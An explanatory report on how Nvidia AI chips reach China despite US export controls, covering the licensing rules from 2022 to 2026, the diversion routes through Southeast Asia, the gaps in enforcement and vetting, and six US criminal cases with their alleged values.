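# Smuggling and diversion of Nvidia AI chips to China through Southeast Asia and the Gulf

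## Which chips are restricted, and what counts as diversion?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, and for most of that time it has told applicants to expect a refusal. The chips still reach China through a trade that, according to court filings, press investigations and a few estimates, runs mostly through companies in Singapore, Malaysia and nearby countries, which order the chips in their own names and pass them on. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that by the end of 2025 computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips had been smuggled into China, roughly a third of the country's total. It put a 90% chance on the true figure being between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

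The scale of smuggling and diversion also matters beyond the dispute between the US and China. One proposal in AI governance is an international halt on training more powerful AI systems, with advanced chips going only to countries that join. Countries would have less reason to join if they could get the chips through a middleman.

### AI chips, servers and H100-equivalents

The GPU, or graphics processing unit, was originally made to draw images on a screen. It performs many small calculations at once, which AI also needs. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the core of AI work is multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), which splits easily into parallel pieces. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Aivres mount the chips in servers, usually eight to a server, and the chips normally cross borders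 in this form. Court papers therefore often count servers or dollars, while estimates count chips.

Chinese buyers can get domestic chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line, but most prefer Nvidia's. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) credited Nvidia's H200 with about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch its data) than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C. The institute argued that the gap is wider in use because Huawei's software malfunctions and is hard to repair in large clusters. Quantity is a tighter limit than quality, as the institute put China's 2025 output of AI chips at 1–4% of American production. The institute was arguing against selling the H200, but prices also suggest that Chinese buyers want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more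 than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-GPU H200 server, three times the price a year earlier, according to one unnamed person cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan.

The models differ so much in speed that a simple count of chips is misleading, so analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a number format AI developers commonly use. The conversion can be calculated from total processing performance (TPP), the measure US regulators use to grade chips, which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 15,832 for the H100 and 36,000 for the B200,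 a Blackwell chip. Dividing by eight gives 8-bit speeds of 1,979 and 4,500 trillion operations a second, so one B200 is about 2.3 H100e and a server with eight of them is about 18.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a crude way to compare chips. It ignores memory, so the H200 counts as exactly one H100 even though its memory is larger and faster. It also depends on the number format. The B300's TPP of 54,000 makes it look equal to 3.4 H100s, but that figure comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the chip runs three times as fast as 8-bit, according to the Institute for Progress. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 matches the B200.

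| Nvidia model | H100e | Treatment under the controls on China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 0.3 | Licence since October 2022 |
| H100 | 1 | Licence since October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | about 0.3 and 1 | Made for China; licence since November 2023 |
| H20 | about a sixth | Made for China; licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 1 | Licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200, B300 | about 2.3 | Licence; denial presumed |
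| GB200 rack (72 Blackwell GPUs) | about 164 | Licence; denial presumed |

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released its first broad rule on advanced computing chips. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip was fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. The A100 and H100 met both tests. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower links to other chips, and sold them in China for about a year.

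BIS closed that opening with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and graded chips by processing performance, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to exports to some forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to any company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there, wherever it took delivery. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not on the list. A Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent could import any number of Nvidia's best chips without a BIS licence if it was buying for itself.

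The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have ended that. It sorted countries into tiers and required a licence almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and modest orders. A customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, without a licence. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months. In the meantime exporters wondered whether the older limits on Chinese-owned companies still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced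 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down chip, to comply with the 2023 rule. China had imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's count, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Washington became willing to approve sales in July, but the Institute for Progress wrote that December that the H20 still needed a licence and had been approved in limited quantities. By then, Chinese regulators had also restricted H20 imports.

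President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar performance. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay deliveries to American customers, and that it will ship no more than half as much to China and Macau as to users in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips before export. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

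Few of these chips reached users. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Epoch AI's list of cases implies a price of about $25,000 for a chip of this class, so those sales would amount to roughly 100,000 chips. CNA reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld import approval, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At the same price, the stockpile would be worth around $15 billion, so either Nvidia sold most of it before that quarter or one of the numbers is wrong. CNA's figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people. Blackwell chips and their successors,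 the Rubin series, remain barred, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

The rule replacing the Diffusion Framework took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinds most of the framework. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits by renting computing power in third countries. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, but their suppliers must file reports.

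### Where a licence is needed

In December 2026 the position is as follows. "China" includes Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of it.

| Destination or buyer | From November 2023 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licence | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia and most other Gulf and Central Asian states | Licence | Licence |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence | Licence, except for deals among preapproved companies |
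| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | None | Licence, except for US-owned recipients |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, most of Europe | None | None |
| Any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, anywhere | Licence | Licence |

Sources disagree about part of the second column. Crowell & Moring's wording implies that BIS was not enforcing destination controls on the second and third rows between May 2025 and November 2026, and Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule "restores" them. By contrast, the Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about forty countries as needing a licence until the change. Nobody disputes the fourth row. In the years when most of the alleged smuggling took place, a sale to a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent needed no licence, so BIS did not review it in advance and the seller was left to check the buyer.

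### Smuggling, transshipment, missing chips and remote access

Reports on "chips going to China" tend to run together four things that the law treats differently.

Smuggling here means physically delivering restricted chips to China without the required US licence. It breaks the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which still apply once the goods are abroad, so a trader in Penang who ships an Nvidia server to Shenzhen needs the licence just as a seller in California does. The H200 opening did not change this, because BIS's case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. An H200 that goes through the American laboratory and arrives under licence is legal, but one bought in Malaysia and sent on without a licence is contraband. Lying to the seller about the buyer may also be fraud where the sale took place. Epoch AI points out that Chinese law does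 not forbid the resale, and reporters have found dozens of dealers offering the chips on online marketplaces. Beijing does limit imports of some Nvidia chips, but for its own reasons.

Diversion means sending goods to a destination or user other than the one declared, so it covers more than smuggling. If a Malaysian company declares itself the end user of restricted servers and then installs them in Malaysia for a Chinese firm's subsidiary, it has diverted them and broken US law, even though they never entered China.

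Transshipment through a third country can be lawful. A server can leave a factory in Taiwan, pass through a warehouse in Singapore and end up in a data centre in Johor, and before November 2026 no step of that journey needed a licence if the final user had no Chinese parent company. Trade statistics alone therefore prove little about diversion. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rank among the top importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Smuggling could explain this pattern, but so could a boom in data centres that rent to Chinese customers.

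Inspectors sometimes cannot find chips at the site where the owner declared them. A shortfall does not by itself establish an export violation. The chips may be in China, but they may also be in a warehouse or another building that the inspector did not visit, or they may have been resold locally, which may not have required a licence. For the largest case of missing chips in its data, Epoch AI therefore models the number diverted to China as a range that starts at zero. News stories and running totals often do not account for this uncertainty.

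Remote access means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network. No chip enters China, and Epoch AI leaves such use out of its smuggling figures. Until November 2026 most of the industry reasonably took it to be legal. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently assuming it lacked them.

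Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million TPP. That is 758 H100s or 334 B200s, a small cluster by current standards. BIS also says its 2023 rule already covered chips installed abroad mainly for a Chinese company's use, which would make some past rentals violations. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and no court has ruled on them yet. Data centres that were already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. As written, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent the same chips there.

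## How do restricted servers reach China, and where do the checks fail?

When a Malaysian company bought a server with eight Nvidia chips in 2025 and declared that it would run the machine itself, no official had to approve the sale. Whether the server stayed in Malaysia depended on the companies that sold and carried it, and on whether anyone later went to check that it was there. US law gave each seller some duty to ask who the buyer was, and most of the public cases center on false answers to that question.

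### From Nvidia to the declared end user

Nvidia sells mainly to other businesses in the trade. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), customers buy directly from Nvidia, from a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or through distributors. Only a few distributors are large, among them TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and they rarely deal with the final customer. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

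The authorised part of this network is easy to survey. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Harithas (2024) counted five official distributors, three authorised server makers and ten authorised resellers in Japan, where Nvidia had its largest sales presence in the Asia-Pacific region. Surveying the network becomes harder when one of these companies resells to a firm outside it.

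The same legal standard applies at each sale. Nvidia or a server maker is liable for what happens after a resale only if it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the goods. Under BIS guidance, a seller must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, and may not avoid information in order to stay ignorant. The standard still favours companies near the top of the chain. Nvidia's direct customer is often a well-known server maker whose order looks unremarkable. The suspicious company may be two or three contracts further down, and much of what Nvidia learns about it comes from people who want the sale to go through. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and whether it had been selling to obvious pass-through companies, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company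 linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia's legal exposure under the knowledge standard depends largely on the answer.

Nvidia says it vets its partners, who help to vet everyone else. After US authorities arrested two people in California in August 2025 on charges of sending its chips to China, the company said it sold mainly to well-known partners who help ensure that sales comply with the rules, as Strohm and Shepard reported in *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*. That spring, four Nvidia executives had given a fuller account on a call with Gregory Allen, then a researcher at CSIS. They told him the company checked whether customers had enough electrical power to run the chips they ordered, where they had incorporated, who was backing them and whether they had Chinese owners. Allen, who took notes, says they claimed these checks made smuggling impossible,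 according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times. Nvidia also requires buyers of high-end servers to certify how and where they will use the machines, and to accept in-person inspections.

Server makers also run their own checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes, that Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells its B300 servers only to companies on an approved list. Buyers must sign a promise not to pass the servers on to restricted parties, and orders of eight or more require an on-site inspection. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one buyer still got approval for 130 servers after inspectors had visited a site without the racks, power or bandwidth to run them, and that sales managers at Nvidia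 and Super Micro helped the order through. If that is right, the check on electrical power that Nvidia's executives had described to Allen worked, but nobody acted on the result. Super Micro says that it is cooperating and that nobody has accused the company itself of wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia as a company either.

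Industry insiders told Harithas that small resellers often screen buyers loosely because they cannot afford the software and trained staff that large distributors use, and because they have seen too few frauds to recognise one. In 2024 he doubted that many H100s would pass through these resellers as surplus stock, since the chip was too scarce for anyone to have a surplus. He thought loose screening mattered more for the weaker chips that the 2023 rule had newly restricted.

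All of these checks depend on a statement from the declared end user. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, models two ways of making a false one. Smugglers can set up shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on. Or they can set up a working cloud company in a third country, place large orders directly with server makers or Nvidia, and re-export part of what arrives. A shell company should fail a test of its power supply, because it has no data centre. A cloud company with premises and paying customers could pass honestly, and visitors would find servers running there but would have to count them to learn that some were missing.

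Sellers also screen buyers against the Entity List, BIS's public list of companies that may not receive US goods without a licence. The list contains only companies that officials already suspect, and Harithas notes that smugglers can close a shell company once it attracts attention. Updates have also been slow. The Commerce Department added no one between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times. On that day it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had been under investigation since 2024 and says it obeys US export controls, and six linked companies. Nvidia keeps a private block list, but hardware worth more than $800 million reached a Megaspeed subsidiary months after Nvidia blocked the company, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*.

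### Freight, customs and the CSIS list of tactics

After the sale, a freight forwarder collects the server. For goods leaving the United States, the exporter or its forwarder must first file the shipment's details in an electronic system that BIS and US customs can read. A server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia does not go through that system.

The charges against the two people arrested in California suggest what such records could reveal. Prosecutors say their company, ALX Solutions, sent at least 20 shipments to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but those companies never paid it. Prosecutors say the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. (Reporters could not immediately reach the defendants' lawyers.) A forwarding company is an unlikely customer for AI chips, and anyone who had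 compared the export filings with ALX's bank records could have seen that somebody else was paying. BIS has the authority to trace shipments through their documents, but Avellar and Grunewald could not tell how systematically it does so. They consider document checks the weaker kind of verification because smugglers can forge papers and hide ownership, and they expect these checks to catch only less sophisticated smugglers.

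Customs officers at the ports rely on the declared contents because of the volume of cargo. Chinese dealers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. In a Texas case, US prosecutors say, smugglers in an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels on chips with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN", TechRadar reported in *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. In The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, a source described similar methods, with doctored export papers and goods passing through several countries and front companies.

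The CSIS report tries to put all this in order. Harithas divides the smuggling route into four stages and lists eleven tactics.

| Stage | Tactics | Examples in the CSIS report |
|---|---|---|
| Initial purchase | Front, shell and dormant companies; surplus stock from small resellers | A Cyprus shell company buying microelectronics for Russia |
| Customs | Bribery; human carriers; hiding chips in ordinary goods or in electronics; dismantling chips | Processors strapped to a traveller from Macau; circuits under wood pulp in Hong Kong |
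| Leaving port | Small private couriers; other people's containers; submersible vessels | Cocaine in a container in Sydney; a drug submarine off Costa Rica |
| Transshipment | Routing through several countries | A hypothetical journey through eight countries |

Harithas judged that ten of the eleven tactics, all except human carriers, had a medium-high or high chance of escaping detection. He did not test these ratings against seizure data. None of the examples involves an AI chip, and some of the tactics suit AI servers badly. Dismantling a chip usually destroys it, so that tactic suits someone who wants to copy the design rather than run the chip. Harithas calculated that 609 H100s would fit in one small freight box and be worth about $24 million at his price of $40,000 each. But smugglers mostly move whole servers, for which false buyers and false labels matter far more than submarines.

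Harithas also argued that a smuggler's chance of success rises steeply with the length of the route, but each added border lowers the odds. A shipment with a 90% chance of getting past each border has only a 59% chance of getting past five, and he concedes that a single badly forged document can ruin an operation. Extra stops do help smugglers hide a diversion, because at each one the goods can acquire a new owner and new papers, and an investigator has one more government to ask for records. Before November 2026 the Malaysian border was hardly an obstacle, because servers entered the country lawfully. Harithas's practical conclusion, that a diversion is easier to stop at the first sale than to unravel later, is more convincing. He proposed certifying distributors and allowing only approved logistics companies to carry the chips, with monthly reports to BIS on consignments that failed to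 arrive.

### Are the servers too heavy to smuggle?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long answered reports of smuggling by pointing to the size of the machines. He said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and that it was implausible to move servers as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant from a legal destination like Malaysia to China. That May, he told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that nobody would risk smuggling because they would lose access to Nvidia's parts and repairs. Weeks later, in Taipei, he told reporters that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes, according to The Business Times.

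Smugglers could move a two-tonne AI system by sea, since ships routinely carry large cars that weigh about as much. The two-tonne figure also seems to describe the 72-chip rack rather than the eight-chip server that most smugglers are said to deal in. Taiwanese prosecutors say the group they charged in August 2026 moved 74 Blackwell servers to China by sea, air and truck, and they cite a text message in which one defendant asks for the driver to bring a forklift. Weight is even less of an obstacle for single graphics cards, which CNAS found on offer alongside servers when it searched three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who gave figures claimed to have on average about 400 chips in stock as cards and 1,200 in servers, though CNAS thinks these numbers are probably unreliable.

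The number of allegations also counts against Huang's claim. Epoch AI counted cases covering almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 17,000 eight-chip servers if all held Blackwell chips, or about 37,000 if all held H100s. These are allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have gone to China. But for Huang to have been right in 2025, essentially all of the allegations would have to be wrong, including the case in which Singapore's police had already arrested three men that February. Deccan Herald's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* reports that a business owner in Shenzhen showed New York Times reporters photographs and messages about a $103 million shipment of servers from Hong Kong to the mainland in 2024.

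The point about parts and repairs is stronger, because a large data centre will have failures and a buyer who cannot call Nvidia must find another way to fix them. It is unclear how much this deters anyone. Harithas thought that chips, unlike the machines that make them, need little or no support after the sale, and Chinese buyers keep paying for chips that come without it.

The servers' weight mostly rules out travellers with processors taped to their legs and pushes smugglers towards commercial freight, which leaves waybills, warehouse receipts and forwarders' invoices. Huang's argument is therefore a reason to expect that investigators could find the servers if enough of them looked. Nvidia has since softened its tone. Its spokespeople now call smuggling "a nonstarter" and say that diverted products get no service, support or updates. That claim concerns the value of a smuggled chip, not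 whether people smuggle them.

### Who goes to look

After delivery, an inspection is the most direct way to find out whether a server is where the buyer said it would be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these inspections, which BIS calls end-use checks, as a critical element of its work. Inspectors match serial numbers against records, but Avellar and Grunewald explain that the records are often inadequate. The licence applications and export filings that BIS holds show how many units a buyer has received over time, not how many should be in the building today. Most buyers do not have to keep an inventory log, because the rules require one only from data centres that BIS has approved in advance, which report to it twice a year. Inspectors also have to check that the servers are real. US prosecutors allege that defendants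 in the Super Micro case had non-working replicas set up for inspectors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, or about 25 per country, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The total covers all kinds of controlled goods, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. Pre-shipment checks are part of the licensing process, so a sale to Malaysia that needed no licence would not normally have prompted one. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of all checks. Neither the annual report nor the July 2026 testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gives the number of checks in Southeast Asia or the number that concerned AI chips, so nobody outside the agency can work out the chance that an inspector visits a given buyer in Johor.

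The table's 2025 budget figure comes from CNAS, the totals for later years from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026), and the enforcement figures from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Enforcement unit | Enforcement positions | Enforcement officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $191 million | not given | not given | not given |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
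| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

Even if all 25 officials had been in place during 2025, which is unlikely, each would have carried out about 65 checks that year on top of other duties. Witnesses at a House hearing in June 2025 described only a handful of export control officers, working with outdated computer systems, according to a summary by Nimitz Tech. A year later, Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He has an interest in a bigger budget, but outsiders agree with him. CNAS estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made $140 million. By comparison, it put BIS's annual enforcement budget at $55 million, based on older budget documents.

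Even so, BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. For 2026, Congress granted three quarters of the $313 million the White House requested. BIS's workload has grown too. It handled about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, and since November 2026 it has also had to review chip sales to the five countries that the new rule added.

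Total penalties and indictments are weak evidence of how well export controls on AI chips are enforced, though BIS cites its penalties as a sign that enforcement has improved. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. Of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025, $95 million came from one settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip design software.

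Nvidia's trade compliance team has about three dozen people, out of 42,000 employees, the New York Times reported. The newspaper also estimated, from spending disclosures, job listings and LinkedIn profiles, that Nvidia had spent more since 2022 on lobbying in Washington than on expanding the team. Sales staff and partners also do some of the customer vetting, but they earn their living from sales, and the employee whom Taiwan indicted was a manager in that part of the business. An Nvidia spokesperson said after the indictment that its employees "have every incentive" to work on compliance with customers.

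Daniel Newman, who runs the technology research firm Futurum Group, told the Times that Nvidia had made its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should have said exactly what they wanted. His argument is reasonable for the rules, which changed several times, but weaker for the duty to follow up red flags, which did not depend on which chips were listed.

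More officers would help, but the two proposals for improving the checks would use people outside BIS. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not be enough for BIS, and they want private auditors accredited by the agency to do much of the inspecting. Harithas worried in 2024 that relying on BIS alone created a single point of failure, since officials from Washington will not know the tricks used at every port. He wanted the United States to train and equip customs services in the transit countries.

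### Where US law runs out

US export law still applies to goods abroad, but it is harder to enforce there. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but an arrest requires a Justice Department indictment and another government willing to hand the suspect over. Even inspecting a foreign reseller's sales records requires the local government's cooperation, which is why Avellar and Grunewald call it impractical to trace chips through foreign firms without formal agreements.

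Transit countries have no general duty to enforce American export rules, and their customs services have other priorities. Harithas explains that customs agencies developed around imports, collecting tariffs and protecting local industry. Exports earn the country money, so few officials want to slow them down. He also judged seven of his eleven tactics more likely in developing countries, which often lack modern scanners and trained specialists. BIS says it has obtained commitments to align export controls in trade agreements with several countries, but admits that gaps remain. Transit governments can still act under their own laws. According to the indictment in Taiwan, authorities there seized 56 servers bound for Japan after the shipment ran into Taiwan's permit requirement for strategic high-tech goods. Prosecutors in Singapore charged the three men arrested in February 2025 with fraud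 against the supplier, which is a crime there regardless of US export rules.

US investigators get even less help in Hong Kong and on the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so trucking servers on to Shenzhen adds nothing to the offence. Chinese customs officers do stop smuggled electronics. Officers on the mainland side of the Macau border caught the man with the processors in March 2023, and Hong Kong officers found the circuits under wood pulp that June. In both cases they were enforcing their own rules on declarations and imports.

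Chinese law does not forbid reselling restricted chips once they are in the country. The Financial Times found from contracts and company filings that Chinese distributors began selling B200s to data-centre suppliers in May 2025 (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). A vendor in Shenzhen told the New York Times in 2024 that he could deliver restricted chips in two weeks. Some buyers are public bodies with little reason to hide from their own government, so investigators abroad can read records of purchases that US officials failed to prevent. The New York Times and C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates using public documents, found more than a dozen state-affiliated entities among the purchasers in 2024. In September 2026 C4ADS used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted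 chips probably reach users in China, one of them direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

American inspectors cannot freely enter a data centre in Shenzhen, so the remaining option is for the chip to report its location. In 2024 Nvidia said that it could not track its products after sale. On 30 November 2026, after questions from the Times, it said it would require buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies the location of AI servers, and would appoint a chief compliance officer. Avellar and Grunewald describe one way location reporting could work. A chip responds to a signal from a trusted computer at a known place, and its response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. They rate the method as highly effective for chips in use. It provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a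 pass-through company may never switch them on.

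## What have US prosecutors charged, and what has been proved?

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department made public six criminal cases over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia AI chips to China. The table gives the prosecutors' version of each case, and the last column shows the latest step in court reported by officials or the press.

| Case | Charges public | Alleged period and route | Chips and value | Said to have reached China | Latest reported step |
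|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California (Geng, Yang) | August 2025 | October 2022 to July 2025, via Singapore and Malaysia | H100s and RTX 4090s; millions of dollars | No total given | One defendant probably sentenced, June 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida (Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen) | November 2025 | September 2023 to November 2025, via Malaysia and Thailand | A100s, H100s and H200s | About 400 A100s | Four arrests, November 2025 |
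| Hao Global, Texas (Hsu, Gong, Yuan) | December 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025, via Singapore, Malaysia and Canada | H100s and H200s; at least $160 million, including attempts | 480 H100s in one shipment; at most about $60 million in all | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro staff and a broker (Liaw, Chang, Sun) | March 2026 | October 2023 to 2025, via Taiwan and Southeast Asia | H100s, H200s and B200s; $2.5 billion bought | At least about $510 million | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang a fugitive |
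| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | From May 2023, via Thailand | 1,250 servers ordered, 750 of them for about $170 million | None | Charges, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California (Lui) | October 2026 | 2023 to 2024, via Malaysia and Singapore | A100s and H100s; over $300 million | Over $300 million | Arrest, October 2026 |

In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments jointly counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The sixteen people in the table plus Hao Global, which pleaded guilty as a company, also make 17, so the table is probably complete up to that date.

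Prosecutors need only probable cause to bring a charge, a much lower bar than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict at trial. Two men and one company have admitted guilt: Alan Hao Hsu and his firm Hao Global in October 2025, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case, a year later. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, but it does not name the person. This is probably one of the two defendants in the ALX case, the only case in the table that prosecutors in that district had brought by then. Public reports show no jury verdict in any of the six cases.

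The joint statement put the alleged smuggling at billions of dollars. The headline values in the table add up to about $3.1 billion, but the goods that prosecutors expressly say reached China total $820 million to $870 million. That range excludes ALX and Janford, for which there is no dollar total. Most of the difference comes from the Super Micro case.

### The servers bought from Super Micro

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. The third defendant, Sun, was a contractor for the company, and prosecutors call him a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

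According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records that presented Company-1 as the end user so that the orders would pass Super Micro's internal approval. They discussed quantities and Chinese delivery addresses on encrypted messaging apps.

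Prosecutors did not name Company-1 or its Chinese customers in the release. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes Company-1 as a Thai corporation and reports that its servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

The $2.5 billion figure in press reports is the value of Company-1's purchases from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, though the reports often treat it as the value of what the three conspired to smuggle. The Justice Department's headline encourages this misreading because it describes an alleged conspiracy to divert "billions of dollars' worth" of servers. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" went to China but put a figure on only one batch, about $510 million worth of US-assembled servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

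The other $2 billion may have gone to China too. Prosecutors may be unable to trace it, or may not need to, because a few well-documented weeks are enough for a conspiracy charge. The US law against smuggling goods out of the country also does not cover the Company-1 servers that Super Micro assembled abroad, though export controls still applied to them. Company-1 may also have used or resold some machines in Southeast Asia. The case therefore supports a range from $510 million to $2.5 billion, but prosecutors allege only the lower figure outright.

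Company-1 made about a fifth of its two years of purchases in roughly three weeks, so its buying rate in those weeks does not represent the whole period. The three weeks came just before 15 May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying with the Diffusion Framework's limits on large orders. A rush to beat that date would explain the burst, though the Justice Department does not give a reason in its release.

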